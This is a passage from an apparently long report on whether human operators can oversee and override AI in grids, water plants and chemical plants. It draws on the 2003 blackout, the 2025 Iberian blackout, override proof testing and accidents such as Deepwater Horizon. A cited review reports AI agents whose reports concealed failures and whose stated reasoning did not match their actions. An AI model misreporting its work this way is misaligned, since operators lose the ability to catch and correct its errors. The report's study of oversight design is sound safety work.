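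The trouble began in the control room of the utility FirstEnergy, where operators relied on alarms from a control system with some four million lines of code, according to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004). Shortly after 14:14, the alarm program stalled while processing an alarm. New data piled up behind it, and the alarms stopped. The system had no way to warn anyone of the failure, so the operators saw what they would have seen on an afternoon with no problems. Most of the system was still collecting accurate data about the grid and sending it to neighbouring companies.

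At 14:41 the computer running the alarm program failed. A backup computer took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's IT staff. They restarted the main computer at 15:08, saw normal diagnostics and believed they had fixed the problem, but the alarms were still frozen. The investigators found no sign that the IT staff had told the operators about the failures, and they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

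The operators had other clues in the room. Paper charts that recorded the state of the grid went flat because the pens kept drawing the last valid reading. The investigators found no indication that any operator noticed or reported the failed charts. Screens that normally refreshed in one to three seconds sometimes took as long as 59 seconds.

Meanwhile, at 15:05, a high-voltage line carrying only 44 per cent of its rated load touched an overgrown tree and disconnected. Two more lines hit trees at 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. FirstEnergy's operators did not know about any of the three losses until about 15:45.

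People outside the control room kept telling FirstEnergy's operators that something was wrong. At 14:32 the neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a shared line that had disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the site, and the FirstEnergy operator repeated that, without an alarm, he saw no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat some of the evidence from its own equipment as a "fluke".

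From 15:35 the calls came faster. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant phoned three times about voltage spikes, and on the last call warned that the plant was close to shutting down. FirstEnergy's operators began to think there was a problem, but on somebody else's system. At 15:42 one of them finally told the IT staff that the computers did not seem to be updating. About three minutes later the shift supervisor told his manager that they seemed to be losing the system.

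By then the only remedy was load shedding, deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. The task force calculated that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before another major line failed at 16:06 could have averted the wider blackout. That load was more than a fifth of the area's peak demand that year. Operators had the authority and, under the industry's rules, the responsibility to order the shedding, but nobody did.

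The task force also thought that by 15:46 it might already have been too late for a large cut to make a difference, partly because the cut needed grew as lines failed. So even if the operators had acted as soon as they recognised the problem, they might not have saved the grid. If they had known about the first lost line at 15:05, they would have had an hour to act. The Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* describes how, once the last line failed, the blackout spread across much of the north-eastern United States and Canada within seven minutes and 263 power plants shut down.

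The control room made it hard for even careful operators to put the clues together. The operator in charge of voltages sat across the hall from those in charge of the lines. They kept separate handwritten logs, and there was no wall map on which a lost line would have stood out. FirstEnergy had given them no simulator training for emergencies. Although the alarms had failed before, the operators took silence to mean that all was well. The task force blamed untrimmed trees and poor planning as well as the silent alarms.

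Similarly, if an AI has issued no warning and no alarm has sounded, an operator with a veto over it will naturally assume that there is nothing to cancel.

### People supervising AI agents

Recent research on supervising AI comes mostly from offices and software teams, and little comes from control rooms. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review much of it in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no new experiment. They argue that long use of AI agents (systems that carry out many steps by themselves) weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. One of these is practical skill, which matters most when the operator has to take over.

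Two of the patterns they describe would also matter for a grid or a chemical plant. Agents often ask for permission to continue, and users who see many such requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts by trusting the agent's stated plan as a guide to what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

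FirstEnergy's alarm program was silent, but accurate data about the grid was still available elsewhere in the same system. An AI agent adds a difficulty that FirstEnergy's operators did not face, because it may produce both the action and the description of it that the operator reads. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases in which agents' reports concealed failures or their stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions. An operator who reads only the agent's account could miss a problem however carefully they read.

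Operators can also check selectively instead of checking everything. In the marking workshops described earlier, Faas and colleagues found that participants reported a better experience when they concentrated on borderline cases, or learned the AI's strengths and weaknesses and looked for errors where it was weak. The published themes concern the participants' experience rather than how many errors each approach caught. In infrastructure, selective checking may miss a failure in an area that nobody had thought of as a weakness.

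### Aids to noticing

The simplest remedy is an alarm that sounds when the alarm system stops working. Bainbridge recommended "alarms on alarms" in 1983, and FirstEnergy's system still had none twenty years later. There is a good case for requiring a similar alarm on any AI that operators may override, so that they learn at once if its data feed or display has frozen.

Designers can only build alarms for problems they have thought of, and alarms can also overwhelm people. At about 15:00 on the day of the blackout, software at MISO, the regional body responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's grid, listed several hundred possible violations of the grid's limits. MISO also received alarms about FirstEnergy's equipment, but its staff, who had to look up which line each alarm referred to, missed them.

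**Independent sensors** let the operator check what the AI reports, provided they measure what the AI is likely to get wrong. Bainbridge passed on a suggestion to wire the most important readings directly to the control room and use computer displays for the detail. FirstEnergy had a few directly wired charts that worked all afternoon, but they showed mainly the grid's frequency and were little help in spotting a lost line.

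The operator also has to believe the evidence. AEP had independent, correct evidence of a line fault and gave it to FirstEnergy twice, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens, which showed no alarms. A rule could have helped by requiring somebody to check the equipment before dismissing an outside report that contradicted the screen.

**Showing the AI's next action** gives the operator time to object, and showing its uncertainty could tell them where to look. Gaube and colleagues say that communicating uncertainty may be a prerequisite for effective oversight, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that it works. An uncertainty display helps only when the AI has some information suggesting it could be wrong. In the earlier grid example, the AI had no data on the repair crew, so it could have shown its order as 99 per cent certain. Showing a plan has a limit too, because people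 may check the plan and then stop watching what the AI does, as the programmers' shortcuts show.

Bainbridge also doubted that operators would look at such displays for long if the computer hardly ever failed. The displays should therefore interrupt the operator when something changes, such as a sudden rise in the AI's uncertainty or an action unlike any it has taken before.

**Explanations** have a worse record. In the experiment with 220 clinicians described earlier, simple explanations made wrong recommendations more harmful. Mitchell and colleagues add that people take fluent writing, or just the presence of citations, as a sign that an AI's answer is accurate. An explanation is more useful if it gives the operator something to check. For example, "Line 2 is available" can be compared with the repair schedule, so it helps more than a smooth paragraph about balancing the load.

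Varied work has some experimental support. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults worked on the same three simulator jobs. For most of them, a computer did one of the jobs for ten minutes before they resumed it themselves. People were better at watching the meters while the computer did the tracking, but the benefit faded with practice. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants to report anything odd in the automated job. They had noticed half of the oddities in tracking, 40 per cent in the meters and a quarter in the fuel system. People therefore missed at least half of the oddities, even though the automated spells were short and they regularly returned to manual work. However, the researchers had deliberately discouraged them from looking for problems.

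No owner would want to make a real AI worse to keep operators alert, even though the complacency experiments might seem to support varying its reliability. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing the rate of computer failures would destroy the operator's trust. The simulator tests with planted faults described earlier avoid that danger. Bainbridge preferred that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was not feasible. This would keep them familiar with the process, but it does not show that they would catch a rare error during the rest of the shift.

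**A second watcher** can fail for the same reasons as the first. The 2010 review found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. In 2003, MISO was in effect FirstEnergy's second watcher. At 12:15, its main tool for assessing the grid gave a bad result because of wrong data. An analyst switched off the tool's automatic five-minute cycle to find the fault, fixed it, forgot to switch the cycle back on and went to lunch. Further data problems kept the tool from working properly until 16:04, about two minutes before the cascade. MISO and FirstEnergy both had impaired monitoring for most of the same afternoon, and neither knew about the other's problems.

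AEP was a better second watcher because it had its own equipment at the far end of the line, but it began to doubt good evidence after FirstEnergy's operators twice told it they saw no problem. So a second person helps most when they have different data, form a view before hearing the first person's, and can insist on a check. Someone sitting beside the operator and looking at the same screen has none of these advantages.

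The second watcher also doesn't have to work in real time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish people who watch individual outputs from those who study an AI's behaviour over days or weeks. An engineer reading a month of logs may see that the AI has been opening a valve further each week, although no single order looked wrong to the operator on shift. Log review can catch slow faults like the leaking tank, but not an order that does its damage within two minutes.

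## Is there time to intervene, and what runs the system afterwards?

An operator who notices a bad order at once can still be too late. Before any harm occurs, the operator must see the order, work out what is wrong with it, choose a response and give the command. The equipment then needs time to obey, since a large valve may take many seconds to close. A veto therefore prevents harm only if:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + equipment response < time until harm

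In the earlier grid example, the AI waits two minutes before it carries out its order. Suppose the operator takes 30 seconds to notice the order, a minute to check it against the repair schedule and 40 seconds to reach a supervisor by phone. That adds up to 130 seconds, so the two minutes run out before anyone presses cancel. A better button would not help, because the delay comes from noticing the order, checking it and reaching the supervisor.

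Diagnosis can take longer than the process allows. At DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms began to sound at 2:51 a.m. one day in November 2014. As Perez recounts, the operators blamed a familiar problem, condensate (mostly water) collecting in the pipes. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

A late veto may still be worth using. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of catastrophic failures, points out that delayed action can prevent further harm without reversing what has already spread. But an owner who cites the veto as a way to prevent harm needs it to take effect before the harm occurs, and the time available ranges from less than a second to more than a day.

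### Grid frequency and voltage

When a large power station fails, the frequency of the grid's alternating current starts to fall. In Europe, automatic reserves begin to respond within two seconds and reach full strength within 30, according to *Blackout and system restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). An operator might not find the right screen in that time.

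Voltage problems can develop even faster. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage around it. Power plants have relays that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high. If a plant is absorbing reactive power when its relay trips, the voltage rises at neighbouring plants, and their relays may trip too. Engineers call this an overvoltage cascade.

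*The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) models whether controls can act in time to stop these relays from disconnecting the plants. The relays in the model wait no more than a second. Fast automatic controls begin to act after 20 to 150 milliseconds. A shunt reactor, a large coil that absorbs reactive power, takes 30 seconds if a person has to switch it on.

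In one simulation, a sudden loss of demand pushed a plant's voltage over its limit, and a relay was set to disconnect the plant after 160 milliseconds. Without any response, the plant disconnected and nine more followed. When automatic controls made the plants absorb more reactive power, the voltage came back down with 28 milliseconds to spare and no plant disconnected.

Sometimes even that would be too slow. If the voltage instantly jumps over the limit and the relay acts before the fastest control can, no response, however large, will save the plant. Albustami and colleagues conclude that only a measure taken beforehand can help, such as lengthening the relay's delay or avoiding the switching that causes the jump.

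### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

An overvoltage cascade blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, and they did not identify AI as a cause. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the full report.

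| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation on the grid; operators in Spain and France act to damp them |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages begin to rise at many points in Spain |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across several regions |
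| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects and the system collapses |

The operators had 57 seconds between the start of the voltage rise and the first large disconnection. If switching a reactor by hand takes 30 seconds, as Albustami and colleagues assume, that left 27 seconds to notice the rise, understand it and choose which reactors to connect. After the Granada transformer disconnected, the rest of the collapse took 27 seconds, less than the assumed switching time. The 30 seconds is a modelling assumption rather than a measurement from that day, but *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the panel also found manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds. In that time, only equipment that adjusts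 automatically could have limited the voltage.

At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and the operators could not connect the rest in time. They had disconnected some of it minutes earlier because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations.

They had also reduced exports to France and switched in 11 transmission lines to damp the oscillations, as *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) describes. This worked, but it raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines add reactive power to the grid. According to ENTSO-E, the voltage was still within its permitted range afterwards. The operators had followed an agreed procedure and damped the oscillations, but this used up some of the voltage margin they would need ten minutes later. Someone who overrides an AI can also solve an immediate problem but leave the grid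 less able to cope with the next fault, for example by cancelling an order to relieve one line.

pv magazine reports that the operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. That gap mattered because several conventional power stations were absorbing less reactive power than the rules required. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, blamed those generators and maintained that its own reactors had worked correctly but could not replace automatic controls. The company has an obvious interest in that account. The panel found many interacting causes, including relays set to trip too early and renewable plants whose reactive power did not respond to voltage.

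Faster human responses would probably not have been enough, and some of the automation failed too. Emergency systems cut off customers as designed, but their designers had planned for a shortage of generation and falling frequency, not for rising voltage. The panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically and extending defence plans to cover fast voltage changes.

If an AI controlled voltage on such a grid, a veto over its individual actions would be oversight in name only during a cascade. Operators could still exercise real control earlier by refusing to run the grid so close to its voltage limits or by insisting on more fast reserves. An owner who claims human oversight should therefore show who sets those limits and when they can change them.

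### Water treatment

Operators of water systems usually have much more time to intervene. In February 2021, an operator at the treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, watched the cursor on his screen move by itself and raise the setpoint for sodium hydroxide from 100 parts per million to 11,100. Water plants add a little of this chemical to reduce acidity, but at high doses it causes burns. The operator immediately restored the old setpoint. The county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, said that without that correction, the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the supply system, and that the plant had further checks along the way.

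The sheriff attributed the change to a hacker, but Oldsmar's former city manager has since said that an employee probably made it by accident. In either case, the timing of the incident helps show whether operators have time to intervene.

| Part of the time budget | Spain, April 2025 | Oldsmar, February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No live view of the shortfall in reactive power | The operator saw the change happen |
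| Diagnosis and decision | Which reactors to connect, and where | The dose was absurd |
| Action | Switching large equipment by hand | Entering the old setpoint |
| Time until harm | 57 seconds to the first large disconnection | 24 to 36 hours, by the sheriff's estimate |

With a day before any harm occurs, an operator could finish dealing with another alarm, phone a chemist and still intervene in time. But the delay helps only if someone notices the change, and the Oldsmar operator was lucky that it was so conspicuous. An AI that raised the dose by 2 per cent a day might go unnoticed for weeks.

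Errors in slow processes also take a long time to correct. Restoring the setpoint changes the dose at once but doesn't correct water that has already passed the dosing pump. If the mistake has been running for ten hours, the plant may have to hold back or discard ten hours of water, and will need another source in the meantime. The operator must therefore be able to stop water leaving the plant as well as override the AI.

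Recovery can take longer still. Perez imagines an AI that diverts electricity from the desalination plants that a country depends on for drinking water. Switching off the AI stops the diversion, but the plants take days to return to full capacity. Israel depends on such plants, and in September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of its desalination capacity, though no AI was involved.

### When "off" is unsafe

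So far, the operator has cancelled one order or restored one setting. If the problem is the AI itself, the operator may want to turn everything off, which can be dangerous.

Machinery standards distinguish a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. The difference matters on escalators, where the emergency button stops the steps at once and can throw people off their feet. That risk is worth taking when someone's clothing is caught, but not to close the station. For ordinary halts, Perez describes a "glide stop" that slows the steps to rest within about a metre and a half.

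A chemical plant must be shut down in the right order as well as gently. It holds material that may be hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. Stopping a cooling pump before stopping the reaction it cools could cause the explosion that the operator was trying to avoid. Trained operators therefore follow a written sequence, and the safety instrumented system has its own. Under US workplace safety law, a court that halts a dangerous operation must let the people needed for a safe and orderly shutdown stay.

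A stopped train can be hit by the one behind it. Under an 1898 rule book that Perez examined, the guard of a stopped train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, laying small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. Today's crews can radio the signaller instead. On current London Underground trains, a passenger's alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations, it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform because passengers can leave a smoke-filled carriage more easily there than in a tunnel.

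A train can also be dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes, which needed a running engine. When the engine caught fire, firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. This removed the fire danger, but nobody there realised that the engine was also keeping the train in place. The air pressure slowly leaked out, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

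An owner should look for the same kind of hidden dependence before giving operators a switch that turns off an AI. The AI may be holding a valve that nothing else controls, or instructions it has already sent may still be waiting in another system. Where several agents work together, as at the Fadhili gas plant, stopping one may leave the others following a plan it is no longer carrying out. For example, if one agent cuts the flow of solvent because another is about to reduce the flow of gas, stopping only the second may leave the plant with too little solvent for the gas coming in. The operator needs to know whether to stop both, in what order, and where to leave each valve.

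### A pause button

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes an intervention control that would suspend the AI, or change how it works, for a limited time instead of stopping it completely. The AI would keep running in the background, ready to take over again.

Herrmann's main example is the brake assistant in a lorry, which can brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the assistant off at junctions and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend it for a preset time and signal when it came back on. Such a button would also have helped the MISO analyst who forgot to restart an automatic cycle on the day of the 2003 blackout.

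The control could do more than pause the AI. Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they need. At the lowest level, the user interrupts the AI and lets it resume. Above that, the user takes over the detailed work for a while, or temporarily changes a threshold or rule. At the highest level, the user has to consider side effects on several processes at once. An operator at a distillation column might hold one valve by hand for ten minutes while the AI continued to control the other, if the engineers had designed it to cope with that. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them on users.

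The case for such a control rests partly on Herrmann's claim that people tend to avoid an emergency stop because it may cause a costly interruption and a slow restart, so they let the process run or find a workaround. The chapter offers no data for this, though it is plausible and fits the operators at Yokkaichi who phoned before stopping the AI and the pilots who rarely break off an unstable landing. But those operators may have been unsure whether anything was wrong, and a less disruptive stop doesn't make a fault easier to recognise.

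Returning control to the AI automatically when a timer runs out also needs care in a plant. A lorry passes the junction in a few seconds, and then there is no more reason for the pause. But if an operator suspends an AI because a sensor has failed, the sensor will still be broken when the timer runs out. Herrmann also allows for a system that ends an intervention by itself if continuing might lead to danger, which would let the AI overrule the operator. For critical equipment, it is probably safer for the system to issue a reminder when the time is up, and for the AI to resume only after an operator has confirmed that the fault is gone.

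### Falling back on older automation

When the AI stops, something else has to run the system. This fallback may be older automation, manual control or both, and each fails differently.

Older automation is usually a better fallback than manual control when it can do the job, because it takes over immediately and doesn't lose skill through lack of practice, as human operators can. At Google's data centres, the rule-based cooling system still works, so an operator can switch off AI mode on suspicion alone, which makes the veto easier to use.

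Handing control from the AI back to a PID loop still needs engineering. The loop's output depends partly on how long an error has lasted, so if it keeps accumulating error while the AI controls the valve, it may open the valve fully when it regains control. Engineers prevent this by making the idle loop track the valve's actual position, so that it starts from where the AI left off.

The older system may also inherit the AI's problem. If the AI failed because of a faulty sensor, a simple controller that reads the same sensor will fail too. An AI that saves energy by running equipment closer to its limits may also hand over the plant in a condition that the old rules rarely had to handle. An owner who stops maintaining the old controller because the AI has made it redundant won't discover these problems until the AI fails.

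### Falling back on people

The fallback at Yokkaichi is for an operator to set the two valves by hand. Operators who did this before the AI took over presumably knew how the column behaved after rain, but one who joined after 2022 may never have done it for a whole shift.

In 1983, Bainbridge warned that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She also noted that operators taking over a manually controlled process would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who takes over from an AI in an emergency has no such time to prepare, and the process is already going wrong.

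Aviation has the best evidence on what people forget when they rely on automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls was mostly intact, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks they normally leave to automation, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

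Manual skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. Both studies compared different pilots at one point in time, so they cannot show exactly how fast anyone's skill declined. Long-haul pilots also get fewer landings of any kind, so automation is only part of the explanation.

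Casner's result is the more worrying one for control rooms. Operators can easily turn a valve by hand, but the AI has taken over the harder task of working out how far to turn it and how that will affect the next unit an hour later.

The most discussed evidence involving AI comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

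Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The difference of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The researchers suggested that doctors who get used to the AI's help may become less attentive without it.

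This was an observational study, so something else may have changed at the same time. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, up from 795 before, and critics pointed out that the heavier workload alone might have led tired or hurried doctors to find fewer growths. The doctors also found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the later examinations that used AI, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Unless the AI made them worse while they were using it, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, so any real effect may have been a lapse of attention that practice would soon correct.

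The study is therefore weak evidence of lasting skill loss, and looking for growths on a video is a different job from running a plant. But the Polish doctors still examined many patients without AI, while operators of a plant whose AI runs constantly get no such practice unless the owner arranges it. There seems to be no comparable study of control-room operators before and after an AI took over their work, though plants with good records of past performance could run one.

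Manual control also takes more people. An operator who supervises six AI-controlled units may be able to run only one or two of them by hand. If the owner switches off the AI over a suspected cyberattack, the investigation may last days, and manual operation will need enough trained staff for every shift. An owner that has cut staff because of the AI can no longer count on those people as a fallback. Only a drill can show whether the remaining staff can run the system manually.

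Some fallbacks are rarely used. After the Iberian blackout, engineers restarted the grid using power from France and Morocco and from local power stations that can start without outside electricity. Power Magazine reports that several of the local restarts failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and those regions had to wait for power from their neighbours. Phone systems at power stations and local distribution companies also failed. Spain's transmission grid was not fully restored until about 4 a.m. the next day, more than 15 hours after a collapse that took less than 90 seconds.

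## How can anyone know that the override works?

The local restarts that failed in Spain relied on an ability that power stations rarely use, and an AI override may go unused for just as long. Somebody notices when a pump that runs all day breaks, because the flow stops, but a broken override can look normal for months until an operator needs it.

Engineers have long had this problem with safety instrumented systems. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones. An override fails safely if it switches the AI off for no reason, which is disruptive but obvious, and dangerously if the AI keeps running after the operator presses the button. Automatic diagnostics catch some dangerous faults. Proof tests are meant to find the rest, which would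 otherwise stay hidden until an emergency.

### The arithmetic of hidden faults

The chance that a safety device fails at the moment someone needs it is its probability of failure on demand. This is lowest just after a test and grows until the next one. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* gives the usual approximation for the average:

average probability of failure on demand = dangerous undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

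The division by two comes from averaging over the interval between tests. If a device develops hidden faults at a constant rate, the chance that it is broken rises in a nearly straight line, from zero just after one test to the failure rate multiplied by the interval just before the next. The average is half that final value.

Suppose an override develops 0.02 dangerous undetected failures a year, or one every 50 years. If engineers test it once a year, the average probability that it would fail when needed is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01, or about one in a hundred. If nobody tests it for ten years, the average is ten times as high, at 0.02 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.1. By the end of the tenth year, the chance that it has already broken is about 18 per cent.

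The formula works only for small probabilities, quick repairs and devices that people rarely need. HSE sets the limit at one demand a year and two demands per test, because otherwise a real emergency is likely to occur before a test reveals the fault. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* also lists the assumptions that failures occur at a constant rate and that each test leaves the device as good as new.

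The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which an AI override doesn't have. Software doesn't corrode over years like a valve, but an update can disable it in a second. If engineers test an override in January and an update in February renames the signal it depends on, its probability of failure is 1 from February onwards, whatever the formula gives. Nobody has good failure data for AI overrides either, and the 0.02 above is only an illustration. The formula is still useful for the parts of the mechanism that wear out, and for showing how quickly confidence should fall when testing stops.

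It also assumes that the test finds every fault. HSE works through an example, with made-up failure rates, of a valve that must close in an emergency. Engineers can move the valve part of the way every three months without stopping the plant, but they can close it fully only during the plant shutdown every four years.

| Fault | Failures a year | Does moving the valve part of the way reveal it? |
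|---|---|---|
| The solenoid (an electrically operated valve that triggers the closing) fails to vent | 0.005 | Yes |
| The valve sticks open | 0.004 | Yes |
| The valve does not close fully, or leaks | 0.001 | No |
| Other, unknown | 0.006 | No |

With only the four-yearly test, the average probability of failure is 0.032. Adding the partial tests reduces it to 0.015. But even if engineers ran the partial test every hour, it would fall only to about 0.014, because faults the partial test cannot reveal could still build up for up to four years.

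A monthly check in which an operator presses the override and watches the screen change to "AI off" is also a partial test. It covers the button, the display and some of the software. Doing it every morning won't help much if nobody checks that the valve has stopped responding to the AI.

A second override adds less protection than it appears to, because a single fault can disable both. If each override has an average failure probability of 0.01 and they fail independently, the chance of finding both broken is only a little over 0.0001. If one fault in twenty disables both, perhaps because they share a power supply or software library, that adds about 0.0005, several times more than the independent faults contribute. Separating the two overrides would therefore reduce the total much more than installing a more reliable button, which would barely change it.

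In each of the following four accidents, people relied on rarely used equipment. None involved AI in the modern sense, but official investigators described the failures in far more detail than any owner has published about an AI override.

### The Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and explosions and fire on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. A blowout preventer, a tall stack of valves on the seabed, was supposed to seal the well. As a last resort, a pair of blades in it could cut through the drill pipe and close over the hole. The crew could trigger the blades from the rig. If an explosion cut the rig off from the seabed, an automatic "deadman" system would trigger them, using either of two control pods, one blue and one yellow.

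The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) concluded that both pods had wiring faults before the accident. In the blue pod, missing or disconnected wires probably produced a false signal that the pod had lost contact with the rig. The pod then kept monitoring for a loss of hydraulic pressure until its battery ran flat, days or weeks before the accident.

In the yellow pod, someone had miswired a crucial valve. Its two electrical coils were meant to pull together but worked against each other, so the valve stayed shut whenever both had power. On the day of the accident, a second flat battery had probably disabled one coil, so the other could open the valve. The deadman system therefore seems to have activated only because one hidden fault cancelled another. By then the drill pipe had buckled to one side. The blades closed only partly, punctured the pipe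 and let the flow resume.

Every week the companies tested the blowout preventer functions used in daily drilling, including a low-pressure way of closing the blades. But no regulation required them to test the high-pressure closing used in emergencies, or the deadman system. A study for the US offshore regulator had warned in 2003 that the first sign of a fault in such a system would be "failure to operate when needed".

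Even a realistic test of the whole system might have missed these faults. Under the industry standard adopted after the accident, crews cut the electrical and hydraulic supplies and check whether the deadman sequence runs. The sequence runs if either pod works, so the test could succeed with one pod not working. The manufacturer's factory test was stricter. It checked each of the four electronic modules (two per pod) separately and cut the supplies in both orders. The board concluded that the faulty wiring could not have passed this test.

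An owner with two ways of stopping an AI should likewise test each one with the other disabled, because a working backup can hide a failure in the primary.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had an emergency cooling device called an isolation condenser. It carried steam from the reactor through pipes in a tank of cool water, where the steam condensed, and the water in the pipes flowed back to the reactor. When the earthquake struck on 11 March 2011, the condenser started automatically. It cooled the reactor faster than the rules allowed, so the operators turned it on and off with a valve.

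At about 15:37 the tsunami cut off the unit's power. The lamps showing the valves' positions went dark, and the operators couldn't remember whether they had left that valve open or closed. The loss of power had also triggered a failsafe meant to isolate a burst pipe. It shut off the cooling by closing other valves in the circuit, though some of them may have stopped partway.

At first, nobody on the shift or in the emergency centres at the plant and in Tokyo thought of the failsafe. The Japanese government's investigation, *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, found that no one on the shift had experienced the condenser in operation before that day. Some of them had heard from older colleagues that a working condenser would blow steam out of two vents in the building's wall with a roar, but nobody went outside to look.

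The operators got another clue at 16:42, when they could briefly read a gauge that showed the water in the reactor falling. They began to suspect the condenser and prepared a pump that could supply water another way. At 17:15 engineers at the plant estimated that the top of the fuel would be uncovered within an hour if the water kept falling. The investigators thought that this should have shown both emergency centres that the condenser was not cooling the reactor properly. At about 17:50 operators went to check the condenser's water tank, but turned back at the doors of the reactor building when a radiation meter went off its scale.

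At 18:18 some of the lamps came back on and showed closed valves. The operators worked out what had happened and opened the valves they could control. This probably made little difference, because other valves, inside the reactor's containment, may have been almost shut, and no one could open those by hand. When the plant's owner inspected the condenser's tank in October, it was still about 65 per cent full, so the condenser had boiled off very little water.

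Operators who knew what a working condenser sounded like, and how it behaved without power, could have realised much sooner that it had stopped, giving them more time to get water into the reactor by other means. The official procedures were little help, since they assumed working instruments and controls. Even with better knowledge of the condenser, the flood might still have ruined it.

Operators of an AI-controlled plant should practice using the override before they need it, and should see how the plant behaves both when the override works and when it fails. They also need to know where each valve will go if the AI's signal disappears, because a position that is safe for one fault may be dangerous for another.

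### The trim cutout on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by tilting part of the tail with an electric motor. Pilots could override it with two cutout switches that disconnected the motor. They could then adjust the tail by turning a wheel beside their seats.

On 10 March 2019, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down soon after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), includes a transcript of the cockpit recording. According to AeroInside's summary in *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the first officer suggested using the cutout, the captain agreed, and the first officer confirmed that it was done. About half a minute later,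 the recording has a sound like the pilots extending the handles on the manual trim wheel. Both pilots strained to turn it and said it was not working.

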